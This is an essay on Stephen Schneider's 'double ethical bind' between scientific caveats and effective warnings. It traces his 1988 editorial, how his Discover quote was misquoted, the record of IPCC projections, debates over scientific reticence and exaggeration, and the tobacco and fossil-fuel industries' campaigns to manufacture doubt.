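# The Double Ethical Bind: Scientific Caution and Effective Warning, from Climate Change to AI

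## What is the double ethical bind, and where does it come from?

The double ethical bind is the conflict between a scientist's duty to state every doubt about a finding and the wish to warn people of a danger in a way they will notice. The American climate scientist Stephen Schneider named it in 1988, with global warming in mind. Doubts take time to explain, but a warning that reaches millions of people usually has to be short, so whoever writes it has to decide which doubts to leave out. The bind can also trouble a doctor who suspects a new disease, or an AI researcher who thinks, but cannot prove, that advanced systems might one day kill a great many people.

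Schneider faced the problem himself, as a climate scientist who often spoke in public. He began working on climate models as a young researcher at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York. The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of him, calls him a key figure in the success of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. By 2001, he had appeared on television hundreds of times and before Congress dozens of times, according to Stanford News Service's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy*.

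### The summer of 1988

In the summer of 1988, the United States had heat, drought and fires, and the press connected them with the greenhouse effect, the warming that occurs when carbon dioxide and other gases hold heat in the atmosphere. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, an editorial in *Climatic Change* (volume 13), Schneider (1988) described how the coverage looked to a scientist fielding scores of inquiries from reporters, politicians and business groups. By July the news weeklies had put the subject on their covers, and newspapers and magazines had run hundreds of pieces, most with very little science. Television showed ruined crops, dry rivers and burning forests, and explained the mechanism with a ten-second graphic of yellow arrows of sunlight coming down and fewer red arrows getting out.

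Most of the stories didn't mention that nobody could say whether that summer had anything to do with the long-term trend. The immediate cause of the drought in May and June was a displaced jet stream that sent storms up into Canada. Schneider's colleague Kevin Trenberth thought unusually cold water in the equatorial Pacific might have displaced it. Schneider had long argued that greenhouse gases could plausibly bring significant climatic change by the middle of the next century, so he was glad of the attention. But it worried him that the link between local heat and global warming was gaining credibility "simply from its repeated assertion". If the next summer was cold and wet, which he thought quite possible, the public might lose interest and scientists might lose some credibility.

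He described the bind as follows. Scientists feel loyal to a method of testing and retesting ideas, and in public that loyalty comes out as remarks full of ifs and buts. Most of them would also like to see the world a better place, which here meant limiting the harm from a changing climate, and that involves promoting a view of one's own. Schneider attached two ethical requirements to this second side: scientists should admit openly what their values are, and should then put effort into advancing them. Television brought the two sides into collision. A spot on a national programme might reach 50 million Americans, but it lasted twenty seconds, and twenty seconds did not "afford time for hedged statements". (To hedge is to add caveats, the stated limits or doubts that a speaker attaches to a claim.)

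Schneider had no formula for the right balance, but he ruled out keeping quiet. He wrote that scientists who avoid speaking to the public because they find it uncomfortable are leaving the task to others, and have themselves partly to blame if they dislike how those others present the science. He held to this for years, warning again at the Stanford seminar in 2001 that if scientists would not explain their fields briefly enough to be heard, "someone else often less qualified" would do it for them.

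The argument rests on two factual claims, that scientists who include caveats get less media coverage and that nobody can influence the public without coverage. Schneider based both on his own experience and offered no measurements. The second claim is weaker now than it was in 1988, when scientists had few ways to reach the public without the television networks. In *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change* (Curry, 2011), the climate scientist Judith Curry objected that his advice treated the mainstream media as the only channel, although scientists by then had blogs and other outlets of their own.

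### The *Discover* interview and what became of it

In October 1989, the magazine *Discover* published an interview by the writer Jonathan Schell in which Schneider described the bind in stronger language. Schneider (1996) later reprinted the passage in full. He told Schell that scientists promise the whole truth, including all the doubts and caveats, but are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of potentially disastrous climate change. To do that, he said, they need broad support, which they can win only by appearing in the media a great deal. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he continued, and scientists also have to simplify, dramatise and say little about their doubts. He said that no formula could solve the double ethical bind, and that each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest. He ended, "I hope that means being both."

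In the editorial, Schneider had said only that media coverage usually meant offering few caveats. The *Discover* version added the scary scenarios and omitted the requirement to declare one's values. Readers who knew his idea only from *Discover* therefore had less reason to think that he set limits on what a scientist might do for attention.

The best-known misquotation came from Julian Simon, a professor of business at the University of Maryland who held that almost every measure of human welfare was improving. In *Resources and Population*, an article for the March issue of the American Physical Society's newsletter *APS News*, Simon (1996) acknowledged that people who warn of real trouble do some good and said he did not criticise honest mistakes. But he called some forecasts "knowingly exaggerated or false". As evidence, he quoted Schneider as saying that scientists "should consider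 stretching the truth" to win broad support. Schneider had not said this. Simon's version replaced Schneider's account of the two duties with those words and left out the last sentence.

Simon told the editor about the false words after the issue was printed, and in August *APS News* published Schneider's reply under a note acknowledging an "erroneous quote". Schneider quoted the whole passage, with the invented words in brackets. He complained that even the version Simon now called correct left out the context, which he had explained to Simon when they debated on Australian television months before the article appeared.

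Shortened versions of Schneider's statement kept circulating. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), in *Google and the quote doctors*, traced one from Bjørn Lomborg's book *The Skeptical Environmentalist* to *The Economist*, then to a *Guardian* column and an article in the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, though he admitted guessing at some of the links. Lomborg printed the full text in a footnote, but *Scientific American*'s editor, John Rennie, complained in *A Response to Lomborg's Rebuttal* that Lomborg usually left out the last sentence or buried it there. In 2002, *The Economist* cut both the first duty and the last sentence, and described the rest as advice to balance the truth against "telling necessary lies". After Schneider's death, Loder (2010), a journalist at the magazine who had no part in that article, put the two texts side by side and said she was sorry.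 A *Detroit News* editorial, which the blog ClimateSight reproduced, ran the remaining fragments together without ellipses to mark the cuts.

In the oddest case, from 2014, two lawyers quoted an almost complete version of the passage in a legal brief but put "should consider stretching the truth" back in, as a comparison sheet hosted by DeSmog shows. They too dropped the last sentence. They cited Schneider's own 1996 reply as their source, although he had bracketed those words there to disown them.

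Quiggin remarked that the people who cut the quotation were doing what they accused Schneider of doing, by leaving out the ifs and buts to make a dramatic point in what they took to be a good cause. The episode also shows that a scientist can state a doubt in full but can't control whether others repeat it, a difficulty that Schneider's description of the bind doesn't address. His last sentence was itself a caveat, and it was the part that people quoting him most often dropped.

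### Whether the full text excuses exaggeration

People still dispute the passage even when its last sentence is restored. Schneider's defenders read it as a complaint about the media. Schneider said in 1996 that he had been expressing disdain for communication by sound bite, and he told Bunting (2003), in *No grey areas in a green's world*, that he had meant the lines about scary scenarios as a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with journalists. He also gave an explanation of his terms that few readers would have guessed. "Being honest" meant covering all the caveats in depth, "being effective" meant presenting all the plausible threats, and nobody gets enough airtime to do either. By those definitions, a scientist who falls short of "honest" has left out caveats but has not lied.

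A scientist who commented on John Q's post gave an example from his own work on theoretical models of the Sun. A new estimate of how much oxygen and neon the Sun contains had conflicted with other solar data. In his papers, he writes that either the estimate is wrong or explaining the solar interior requires new physics. But he would feel justified in telling a reporter that the estimate is simply incorrect, because that is how he reads the evidence.

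Steve LaBonne, a forensic scientist, disagreed with him in the same discussion. "Hoping that you can be honest really isn't nearly good enough", he wrote. In court he discloses the limits of his results before cross-examination, because a witness who slants the truth for one side soon becomes useless to that side. He would have accepted Schneider admitting to a temptation that scientists must resist, but he objected that Schneider had spoken of it as something to balance. Several readers of ClimateSight also found the full text little better than the cut one. One argued that the public listens to scientists because it assumes they follow the duties of science, and has no particular interest in what they want for the world as human beings. Not all of these critics doubted global warming. LaBonne described himself as very far from a denialist and thought the remark had damaged a cause he took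 seriously.

Some of Schneider's wording supports his critics. A "balance" between two things suggests giving up a little of each. In the 1988 editorial, which he wrote himself rather than saying to an interviewer, he referred to "uneasy trade-offs" and asked for metaphors that would not do "too much damage" to the complexity of the science. He was therefore willing to accept some damage, in the form of simplification and omission. He did not recommend saying anything false in either text, and in 1996 he rejected the idea that the end justifies the means. But omission can still mislead, because people who hear the worst scenario without its odds may come away with a false belief even if every word they heard was true. Schneider offered remedies, including apt metaphors and longer writings for those who want the detail, but he left the limit to each scientist's judgement. He knew this limit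 was loose. In a book that Scientific American quotes, he wrote that one scientist's clear simplification could be another's "irresponsible oversimplification".

Curry objected on different grounds, arguing that the bind arises only when scientists try to influence the public and policy, not when they talk to the media about their latest research finding. Schneider might have partly agreed, since the wish to promote a view is one of the two sides of his bind. But the summer of 1988 is hard to square with her argument. Reporters wanted to know whether the greenhouse effect had caused the drought, and a scientist with no policy in mind had the same twenty seconds to answer as an advocate. The difference is that such a scientist can give the hedged answer and not much care if the programme drops it, so the bind is a problem for scientists who do care.

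### Reach and trust

A caveat may reduce a speaker's reach, meaning the number of people who get the message, or the audience's trust in the message and the speaker. People arguing over Schneider's words tend to conflate the two. If a producer cuts a hedged answer from the evening news, the scientist loses reach. If the answer airs and viewers conclude that the experts do not know what they are talking about, the scientist loses trust.

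Schneider's 1988 editorial argued that caveats limit how many people a scientist reaches. He feared that scientists would lose the public's trust if they claimed too much, or let the press do so for them, and a cold summer followed. LaBonne's rule for the witness stand rests on the same concern. Others assume that caveats themselves reduce trust. One ClimateSight reader defended Schneider by arguing that people who saw all the statements of uncertainty would think climate change was "a shaky topic in science". The two fears are compatible, because a caveat might reduce trust somewhat at first but prevent a much larger loss if a cold summer comes a year later.

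Reach and trust also require different evidence. An experimenter can measure how caveats affect trust by giving one group a text with caveats and another group the same text without them. This does not show how caveats affect reach, because the experimenter has supplied the audience. To study reach, a researcher would have to look at what editors run and what people choose to read and pass on. So even a firm finding that caveats do not reduce trust would not refute Schneider's original argument, which was about airtime.

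### Three kinds of uncertainty

The doubts that Schneider wanted scientists to state also come in different kinds. *Epistemic uncertainty* is a gap in what anyone knows. No doctor can say whether a drug is safe to take for thirty years if it has been on sale for only five. *Consensus uncertainty* is disagreement among experts or between sources of data. One builder may think a crack in a wall shows that the house is sinking, while another blames old plaster for the same crack. *Technical uncertainty* is the margin of error around a number, usually given as a range. If a kitchen scale accurate to within five grams reads 500 grams, the true weight is between 495 and 505.

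The summer of 1988 involved all three kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knew for certain what had pushed the jet stream out of place. Researchers disagreed about whether one year's weather could be attributed to a global trend. Groups in East Anglia and New York had estimated the previous century's warming at about 0.7 degrees, with a margin of error. Schneider's phrase in the editorial, "technical uncertainties", seems to have covered all of these.

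In later work, which Curry quotes, he distinguished objective from subjective probability. The odds on a fair die are objective, and anyone can check them by rolling it enough times. When a system has many interconnected parts and scientists are unsure how strongly one affects another, they have to use judgement, and the resulting probability is subjective. This distinction concerns where a probability comes from, while the three kinds of uncertainty concern what is in doubt, so a single range for future warming can include both a technical margin and a good deal of expert judgement. The three kinds are probably not equally hard to convey in twenty seconds. A range is quick to state. "Experts disagree" is just as short, but it leaves listeners to work out which expert to believe. A gap in knowledge means little to them until the speaker explains what is missing and whether it matters.

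## Have climate scientists understated the danger or overstated it?

Schneider's critics feared that scientists who wanted attention would exaggerate. Climate scientists have been publishing projections since the late 1980s, so their record can now be checked against decades of measurements. Their projections of global temperature have mostly been about right. When researchers first checked the projections of sea-level rise and Arctic ice loss, they found them too low. The clearest exaggerations come from headlines, campaigns and the use of one extreme emissions scenario, though scientists contributed to some of these.

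### Projections against measurements

In 2013, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists lean towards caution, by which they meant less alarming predictions. Three of the four authors study how science works, and the fourth is a climate scientist. They collected earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what had happened since, and made no new measurements.

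The largest gap between projection and observation was in sea level. In 2001 the IPCC had projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, according to a 2007 comparison by the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues. *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 review by an international group of climate scientists, put the gap at about 80% and found that Arctic summer ice had shrunk faster than in any of the models behind the IPCC's 2007 report. Temperature stayed within the projected range, though in its upper part, rising by 0.33 degrees in the 16 years after 1990. Brysse and colleagues also point out that none of the IPCC's projections allowed for the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

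They also found some over-prediction. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. had shown that temperature and sea level had both risen less than the IPCC predicted in its first report, in 1990. In 2007, the IPCC wrote that people had "more likely than not" contributed to an increase in intense hurricanes. Three years later, ten experts with a wide range of views were unsure whether the changes went beyond natural variation.

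This is thin evidence for a general verdict on climate scientists. Brysse and colleagues used comparisons that were already published, and they concede that these cover a small part of all climate projections. Researchers are probably more likely to publish a comparison when something has surprised them, so the collection may contain more misses than a random sample would. Some of the cases also overlap. A model in which Greenland loses ice too slowly will get both the ice sheet and sea level wrong because of a single mistake. Brysse and colleagues described *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* as independent support for Rahmstorf's result, but it drew on much of the same data, and Rahmstorf helped write it.

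The records were also short, and longer ones have made the evidence less one-sided. In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 model projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the measurements, and 14 did after the team accounted for how actual greenhouse gases and other influences differed from what the modellers had assumed. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked the IPCC's second report, from 1996, whose middle projection was about 8 centimetres of sea-level rise over thirty years. The sea rose by about 9. The near match was partly luck, because the IPCC had underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by over 2 centimetres and partly offset that error by overestimating other sources.

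Arctic summer ice set a record low in 2012, while Brysse and colleagues were revising their paper. By 2025 it was down by about 40%, according to RealClimate (2025), a blog by climate scientists, and 2007 and 2012 still stood out as exceptional years. The models of the 2000s had projected too slow a decline, but people who expected the ice to vanish within a few years were wrong by much more.

### Why scientists might lean towards caution

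Brysse and colleagues blame the professional norms of science for understatement. Scientists admire restraint and dispassion, and a dramatic conclusion feels like a failure of both, so they ask for more evidence before accepting it than they would for a dull one. The paper calls this "erring on the side of least drama". A common statistical convention also makes scientists cautious. They often accept a new effect only if chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. This reduces false alarms, but it also means they miss more real effects.

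Pressure from contrarians also pushes scientists toward understatement, but Brysse and colleagues doubt that it fully explains the pattern, because they see the same reluctance where no industry had anything to lose. In the 1980s many palaeontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that his colleagues favoured whichever hypothesis satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

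A false alarm can also do harm. In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chlorine compound over the Arctic, and in February they warned in a press release that an ozone hole might open that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, the cloud particles on which the destructive reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared. *The Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Schneider had feared something similar in 1988, though from a cool summer rather than a warm winter. In 2011, after a long cold spell, an Arctic ozone hole did open, comparable in size to some of those over Antarctica.

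In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2019) called these examples "weak tea" as evidence of a general aversion to drama. He thinks they show a different bias, towards reasoning with numbers. He also pointed out that plenty of scientists have made dramatic predictions. Some extended a curve to forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s, and Schmidt criticised their forecasts for having no physical basis. Rahmstorf replied in the comments that such scientists are exceptions. He wrote that a scientist who makes a bold claim risks ridicule from colleagues, and that an assessment many authors must agree on tends towards the lowest common denominator.

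Schmidt complained that the theory is hard to disprove, since reticent scientists won't admit to reticence. But Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, came close when he told Brysse's team that scientists' best guesses for many IPCC scenarios were worse than what the IPCC published. This is only one man's account of what his colleagues believed, so it suggests a pattern but doesn't establish it.

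Schmidt considered another possible motive, which he called a "reverse double ethical bind". Some research suggests that fear is a poor way to get people to act on a slow problem, so scientists might play down the worst cases to keep the public hopeful. He thought there was little evidence that they do, but the possibility complicates Schneider's picture, in which scientists who want to be effective are always tempted to tell the scarier story.

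### The sea-level range of 2007

The argument that climate scientists have been too reticent depends heavily on one projection. A table in the IPCC's 2007 *Summary for Policymakers* gave ranges for sea-level rise between the last two decades of the twentieth century and the 2090s. The lowest figure was 18 centimetres, in the mildest scenario, and the highest was 59, in the warmest.

An ice sheet can lose ice by melting at the surface or by sliding into the sea. Models could calculate the melting reasonably well, but glaciers at the edges of Greenland and Antarctica had begun to slide faster. Some were losing the floating ice shelves that had held them back, and meltwater trickling through cracks was lubricating the ground beneath others. Nobody could yet model this faster sliding properly, so the IPCC assumed that ice would keep flowing at its average rate from 1993 to 2003 for the rest of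 the century.

Rahmstorf, who was in the German delegation when governments met in Paris to discuss the summary, explained the arithmetic in a post for RealClimate (2007). For the warmest scenario, the central estimates were 28 centimetres from the expansion of warming water and 12 from mountain glaciers. Changes at the surface of the ice sheets subtracted 3 centimetres, because the models projected that Antarctica would gain more snow than Greenland lost, and the faster flow of the ice added 3. The two ice sheets, the largest bodies of ice on Earth, therefore made no net contribution to the total of 40 centimetres.

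The IPCC disclosed all of this. In the table's heading, it noted that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In the text below, it wrote that the upper figures would grow by 10 to 20 centimetres if the flow increased in step with temperature, that "larger values cannot be excluded", and that it understood too little to give a best estimate or an upper limit. In the full report, the IPCC (2007) also considered the chance that the faster flow was temporary, but that would have lowered the projection by only 2 centimetres, so most of what the range left out would have raised it. The IPCC stressed that it could not judge how likely any of these possibilities was. It therefore reported all three kinds of uncertainty (the summary also recorded "no consensus" on the size of the ice-flow effect), but the range reflected mostly technical uncertainty, and the rest appeared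 in the accompanying text.

Many journalists reported the numbers without the accompanying text. Some wrote that the IPCC had cut its upper limit for sea-level rise from 88 centimetres in 2001 to 59, others to 43, and several took this as good news. But the 88 included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice that the 59 left out. According to a footnote in the summary, the two reports would have had similar ranges if they had treated uncertainty the same way.

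Rahmstorf's delegation had proposed taking ice flow out of the table completely so that readers could see what the range covered, but nobody supported the idea. He had other reasons to think the range too narrow, including that the models had underestimated past sea-level rise. They produced a rise of 1.2 millimetres a year between 1961 and 2003, when the measured rise was 1.8. He thought nobody could rule out a rise of more than a metre, though he did not predict one.

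In this case the caveat contained the more alarming news, so leaving it out made the danger look smaller. A scientist would miss this if they assumed, as people who argue about Schneider's bind usually do, that a caveat weakens a warning.

It is harder to say whether the authors were being timid. Brysse and colleagues list several alternatives the authors had, such as presenting the range as a probable lower bound, or publishing several rough estimates and discussing how credible each one was. The authors considered both. Several of them said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible with the information they had, and the rough methods were too new to have gone through peer review. Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be true, but they note that the group chose a less alarming option than the alternatives.

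James Hansen, the NASA climate scientist whose 1988 Senate testimony helped make global warming famous, argued in a 2007 paper, "Scientific reticence and sea level rise", that his colleagues were failing to convey the danger that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets might disintegrate. He used "scientific reticence" to mean a tendency to understate or withhold alarming conclusions. He described a pressure to write papers that "do not push too far and are larded with caveats", and thought that the IPCC's need for consensus made it even more cautious. Two years later he added that scientists worry more about raising a false alarm than about doing too little in a real emergency. Brysse and colleagues took up this difference because a general fear of being wrong would lead to errors in both directions.

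Later IPCC reports project more sea-level rise and include changes in ice flow. The 2013 range was 26 to 82 centimetres for the last two decades of the century. The 2021 range was 28 centimetres to 1.01 metres by 2100, and the IPCC warned, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres was possible under very high emissions. These ranges use different dates and scenarios from the 2007 one, so the comparison is inexact. But even the middle scenario in 2021 ran from 44 to 76 centimetres, so the increase isn't only at the extreme end. Nobody can know until the 2090s whether the 2007 range was wrong, but the later projections rose, as the IPCC's own caveats had suggested they might.

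Hansen's complaint is still current. In March 2025, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published David Spratt's article *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?* Spratt cites Hansen's paper, Brysse's, and a 2022 article that called the possibility of climate change ending humanity dangerously underexplored. He had already taken a firm side in *What lies beneath*, a report he wrote with Dunlop for a campaigning centre in Melbourne, which blamed a culture of "failure and scientific reticence" for the state of climate policy. That claim goes well beyond the evidence on sea level, because a government can ignore an accurate projection as easily as a cautious one.

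### The charge of exaggeration

Alex Trembath thinks the error is now overstatement. He is executive director of the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that looks mainly to technology to solve environmental problems and has no connection with the Melbourne centre. In "Merchants of Certainty", an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he argues that uncertainty about the harm from warming was always a good enough reason to cut emissions. He says climate advocates came to treat doubt as a form of denial and began to offer certainties that the science did not support. Clara Collier, the magazine's editor, introduced the essay in *Justified True Belief* as a case of "science communication gone wrong".

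Trembath begins with temperature targets. The economist William Nordhaus first proposed a limit of two degrees as a thought experiment in 1975, and in 2015 governments wrote it into the Paris Agreement, along with an aim of 1.5. Trembath points out that the climate does not change suddenly at either number, and that the risks grow as the world warms. But a target can still be useful, just as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is useful even though driving at 51 is only slightly more dangerous. Trembath allows that a shared number may have helped governments to act together.

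Many people have wrongly treated the target as a cliff. In 2018 *The Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". Trembath calls this an obvious misrepresentation, and the IPCC report behind it supports him. The IPCC had calculated that the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 to hold warming to 1.5 degrees with little or no overshoot. Twelve years was the time left to make that cut, and the IPCC did not say that catastrophe would follow if countries missed it.

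Scientists have helped spread this confusion. *Mother Jones* reported in *Why Describing Climate Shifts as "Tipping Points" May Backfire* that the climate scientist Robert Kopp and his colleagues found references to a "1.5-degree C tipping point" in scientific studies as well as in the news. Parts of the climate system may well have tipping points, but researchers know little about where they are. One estimate put the threshold for the collapse of a major Atlantic current anywhere between 1.4 and 8 degrees.

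Trembath next criticises RCP8.5, the highest of four standard scenarios that modellers use to compare results. The number stands for 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre by 2100. The scenario's designers reached that level by assuming that the average person would use six times as much coal by the end of the century. Trembath objects that scientists treated this as "business as usual", and that thousands of papers a year rely on it. Some climate scientists agree with him. Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* in 2020 that calling it business as usual was misleading. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it the same year, arguing that total emissions since 2005 had followed RCP8.5 more closely than the other three. That is a fair argument for using it to study the next few decades, but it does little to support the coal assumption for 2100.

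There are good reasons to run an extreme scenario, as even Pielke, one of its most persistent critics, accepts. For example, a strong push on the climate makes its effects easier to distinguish from ordinary variation. The harm comes when readers mistake the result for a forecast.

The dispute became political in May 2026, after researchers revising the scenarios judged RCP8.5 and its successor less plausible than before. President Trump claimed that the IPCC had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", according to *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, a critical survey by the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters. *National Review*'s editors used the revision against "climate alarmism" but acknowledged that it could be read as justifying current climate policy. That reading has merit, because if policy and cheaper clean energy have made a coal-heavy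 future less likely, the scenario is out of date but the physics in the models is unaffected.

### Blaming single storms and heatwaves

Trembath is most critical of event attribution, which estimates how much climate change contributed to a particular heatwave or flood. Researchers compare the event with similar events in a simulated world without the added greenhouse gases. In one case, they concluded that climate change had made an Indian heatwave 30 times more likely. Trembath notes that they also found it was only about one degree hotter as a result, and he accuses them of statistical theatre to get a big number into the headlines.

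Both figures can be true. Suppose the hottest day of the year in some city follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree. The hottest day will be at least three degrees above average about once in 740 years. If the whole curve shifts up by one degree, that temperature is only two degrees above the new average and is reached about once in 44 years, which makes it 17 times more likely. Trembath knows this, and calls it basic statistics. His complaint is about which figure goes into the press release, and it is a reasonable one, since many readers will take "30 times more likely" to mean something much more drastic than one degree. Giving both figures would prevent that misunderstanding.

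His wider claims are weaker. He calls it absurd to imagine a modern population without the emissions that made it modern. But researchers hold the population fixed to isolate what the gases did to the weather, as a doctor compares treated patients with similar untreated ones. He also quotes Friederike Otto, a leader in the field, saying that its founders had the courts in mind. That is a good reason to check the work carefully, but it doesn't show that any result is wrong.

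He then describes event attribution as a break with the IPCC, which looks for trends. He concludes that there isn't enough evidence of a significant human influence on natural disasters today. But he has just granted that heatwaves and heavy rain have become measurably more intense, and both can be disasters. The IPCC itself wrote in its 2021 report that some recent hot extremes would have been extremely unlikely without human influence. It also judged that the share of tropical cyclones reaching the top three categories had likely grown over the previous four decades. His conclusion is better supported for floods and droughts, where the IPCC found changes in some regions but no clear worldwide trend.

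### Do the summaries exaggerate?

Most of Trembath's examples concern what campaigners, journalists and lawyers did with the science, so they mostly don't challenge the IPCC's own projections. Individual papers can overstate the danger too. According to a news roundup by AllSides, *Nature* retracted an influential study that had overestimated the economic damage from climate change, after central banks had used it to plan for risks.

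In the 2026 working paper *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims, comparing the IPCC's technical summaries with its summaries for policymakers, and the policymakers' summaries with newspaper stories. Claims became more severe at both steps but stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepted. Most of the shift came from emphasising the higher numbers in a range, and almost none from picking the worst emissions scenario. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, reports that the shift in the policymakers' summaries was between 4% and 13% of the largest possible distortion on the study's scale, and that newspapers added a further 5% to 9%.

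Pielke calls the findings preliminary, since the data are not yet public, but he also writes that they comprehensively refute the idea that scientists purposely underplay the danger. Brysse and colleagues, however, described an unintended bias. They compared projections with what later happened, whereas Galiani and colleagues compared one text with another. A summary can emphasise the top of a range that is itself too low. In 2007, when by Pielke's account the shift towards severity was greatest, the IPCC left faster ice flow out of its sea-level range.

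## How did industries turn admitted uncertainty into a case for doing nothing?

Schneider expected scientists to lose airtime if they included caveats. Cigarette makers, and later oil and coal companies, found the same caveats so useful that they paid to publicise them. This is manufactured doubt, an interested party's organised effort to delay action by making a risk look less certain than the evidence shows. It requires few outright lies, because scientists have already published the doubts. A company can repeat them accurately and let readers draw a conclusion that the scientists did not.

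The tobacco and fossil-fuel campaigns used much the same method. They took a caveat that scientists had stated, treated "not fully certain" as "not known", and argued that action should wait for proof. They paid for research into other causes, asked journalists to give both sides equal time, and called the people who objected alarmists. Many of the planning documents are now in public archives because of lawsuits and leaks.

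### From a caveat to a demand for proof

According to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, the heads of most of the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 because the press had begun to report evidence against their product. Three weeks later they ran the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers.

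The tobacco companies began with a fair point, writing that cancer researchers did not regard the mouse experiments linking smoking with lung cancer as conclusive. They then cited unnamed "distinguished authorities" for the claims that lung cancer had many possible causes, that experts disagreed about which was to blame, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". This stretched the limits of one kind of experiment into a claim about all the evidence. They dismissed the statistics on smokers by saying they could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life. They also told readers that critics had blamed tobacco for nearly every disease over 300 years and had dropped each charge for lack of evidence, as if a lack of proof showed that tobacco was harmless.

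The oil industry did something similar with climate models. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that the balance of evidence pointed to a human influence on climate, but that it could not yet measure this influence well because the signal was still emerging from natural variation. Three years later Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main trade association, circulated a draft plan for a campaign against the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gases. Thirteen people had worked on it, including staff from Exxon, Chevron and the electricity company Southern. *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) claimed that nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing or, if it was, whether humans had "any influence on it". The plan repeated the IPCC's caveat but left out its conclusion. Coal and electricity companies had already described this tactic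 in a 1991 strategy, which the Senate Budget Committee quotes: "Reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

Walker's team said they wanted to argue about the science because opponents of the treaty had mostly complained about its cost, which made the United States look selfish. The team thought doubts about the science would give the country a stronger moral position. They also had a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans". When the pollsters told people that some scientists saw too little evidence of a long-term change due to human activity, 58% said they were more likely to oppose the treaty.

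Frank Luntz, a pollster who advised Republicans, gave similar advice in a memo that became public in the early 2000s. He warned that voters would change their views if they thought the science was settled, so politicians should "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". *Before Rubio, Before Luntz* (Halperin, 2013) quotes another line, where Luntz described the debate as "closing [against us] but not yet closed".

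In a 2006 Frontline interview, Frank Luntz confirmed that he had written the passage about certainty. He dated it to 1997 or 1998, said the science was uncertain then, and said he would no longer write it. That date is doubtful for the memo as a whole, because the memo discusses a decision on arsenic in drinking water that President Bush made in November 2001. Luntz's defence also fits poorly with the word "closing". He could see which way the evidence was moving, and he was advising his clients on how to use the time left.

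### Other causes, equal time and "alarmists"

In the Frank Statement, the cigarette companies promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity". They did not mention that the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton would run the new research committee from an office one floor below its own, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The committee later sent a booklet on the "cigarette controversy" to 176,800 American doctors and 15,000 more copies to editors, reporters and members of Congress, according to a passage from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*.

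The research a company pays for may be sound. A careful study of air pollution and lung cancer would add to knowledge, but it would also lengthen the list of "possible causes" and give the company another reason to say the question was open. Funding is harder to defend as research when the sponsor has already chosen the conclusion. Walker's team proposed a Global Climate Science Data Center with a budget of $5 million, part of it for research contracts to fill "gaps in climate science". Their example of a gap was the lack of a complete critique of the IPCC's research. The centre would also seek out scientists whose work "supports our position" and pay grants for advocacy.

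In 1969 someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson proposed adding text about health to cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product", the writer explained in a passage reproduced in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Doubt was also the means of "establishing a controversy", which would give the industry a chance to present what the writer called the real facts. The writer may have believed those facts, but the plan did not require them to be true, only that people keep thinking there were two sides. Three years later Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described its strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", as quoted in SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal*.

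Journalists helped for honourable reasons. Many felt obliged to give space to those who doubted global warming, according to Nieman Reports. By 1997 this habit was weakening, and Walker's team quoted an environmental campaigner who was pleased that most stories no longer treated warming as a theory on which reasonable scientists could differ. To reverse that, the team planned to recruit and train five scientists who were "new faces" in the debate, offer them to newspapers and radio shows, and count the share of articles that raised questions about the science. They would consider it a victory when coverage showed "balance". Equal time helps doubters especially when a broadcast allows only Schneider's twenty seconds. If each side gets ten, viewers can't tell that one guest speaks for most of the field and the other for a handful of people.

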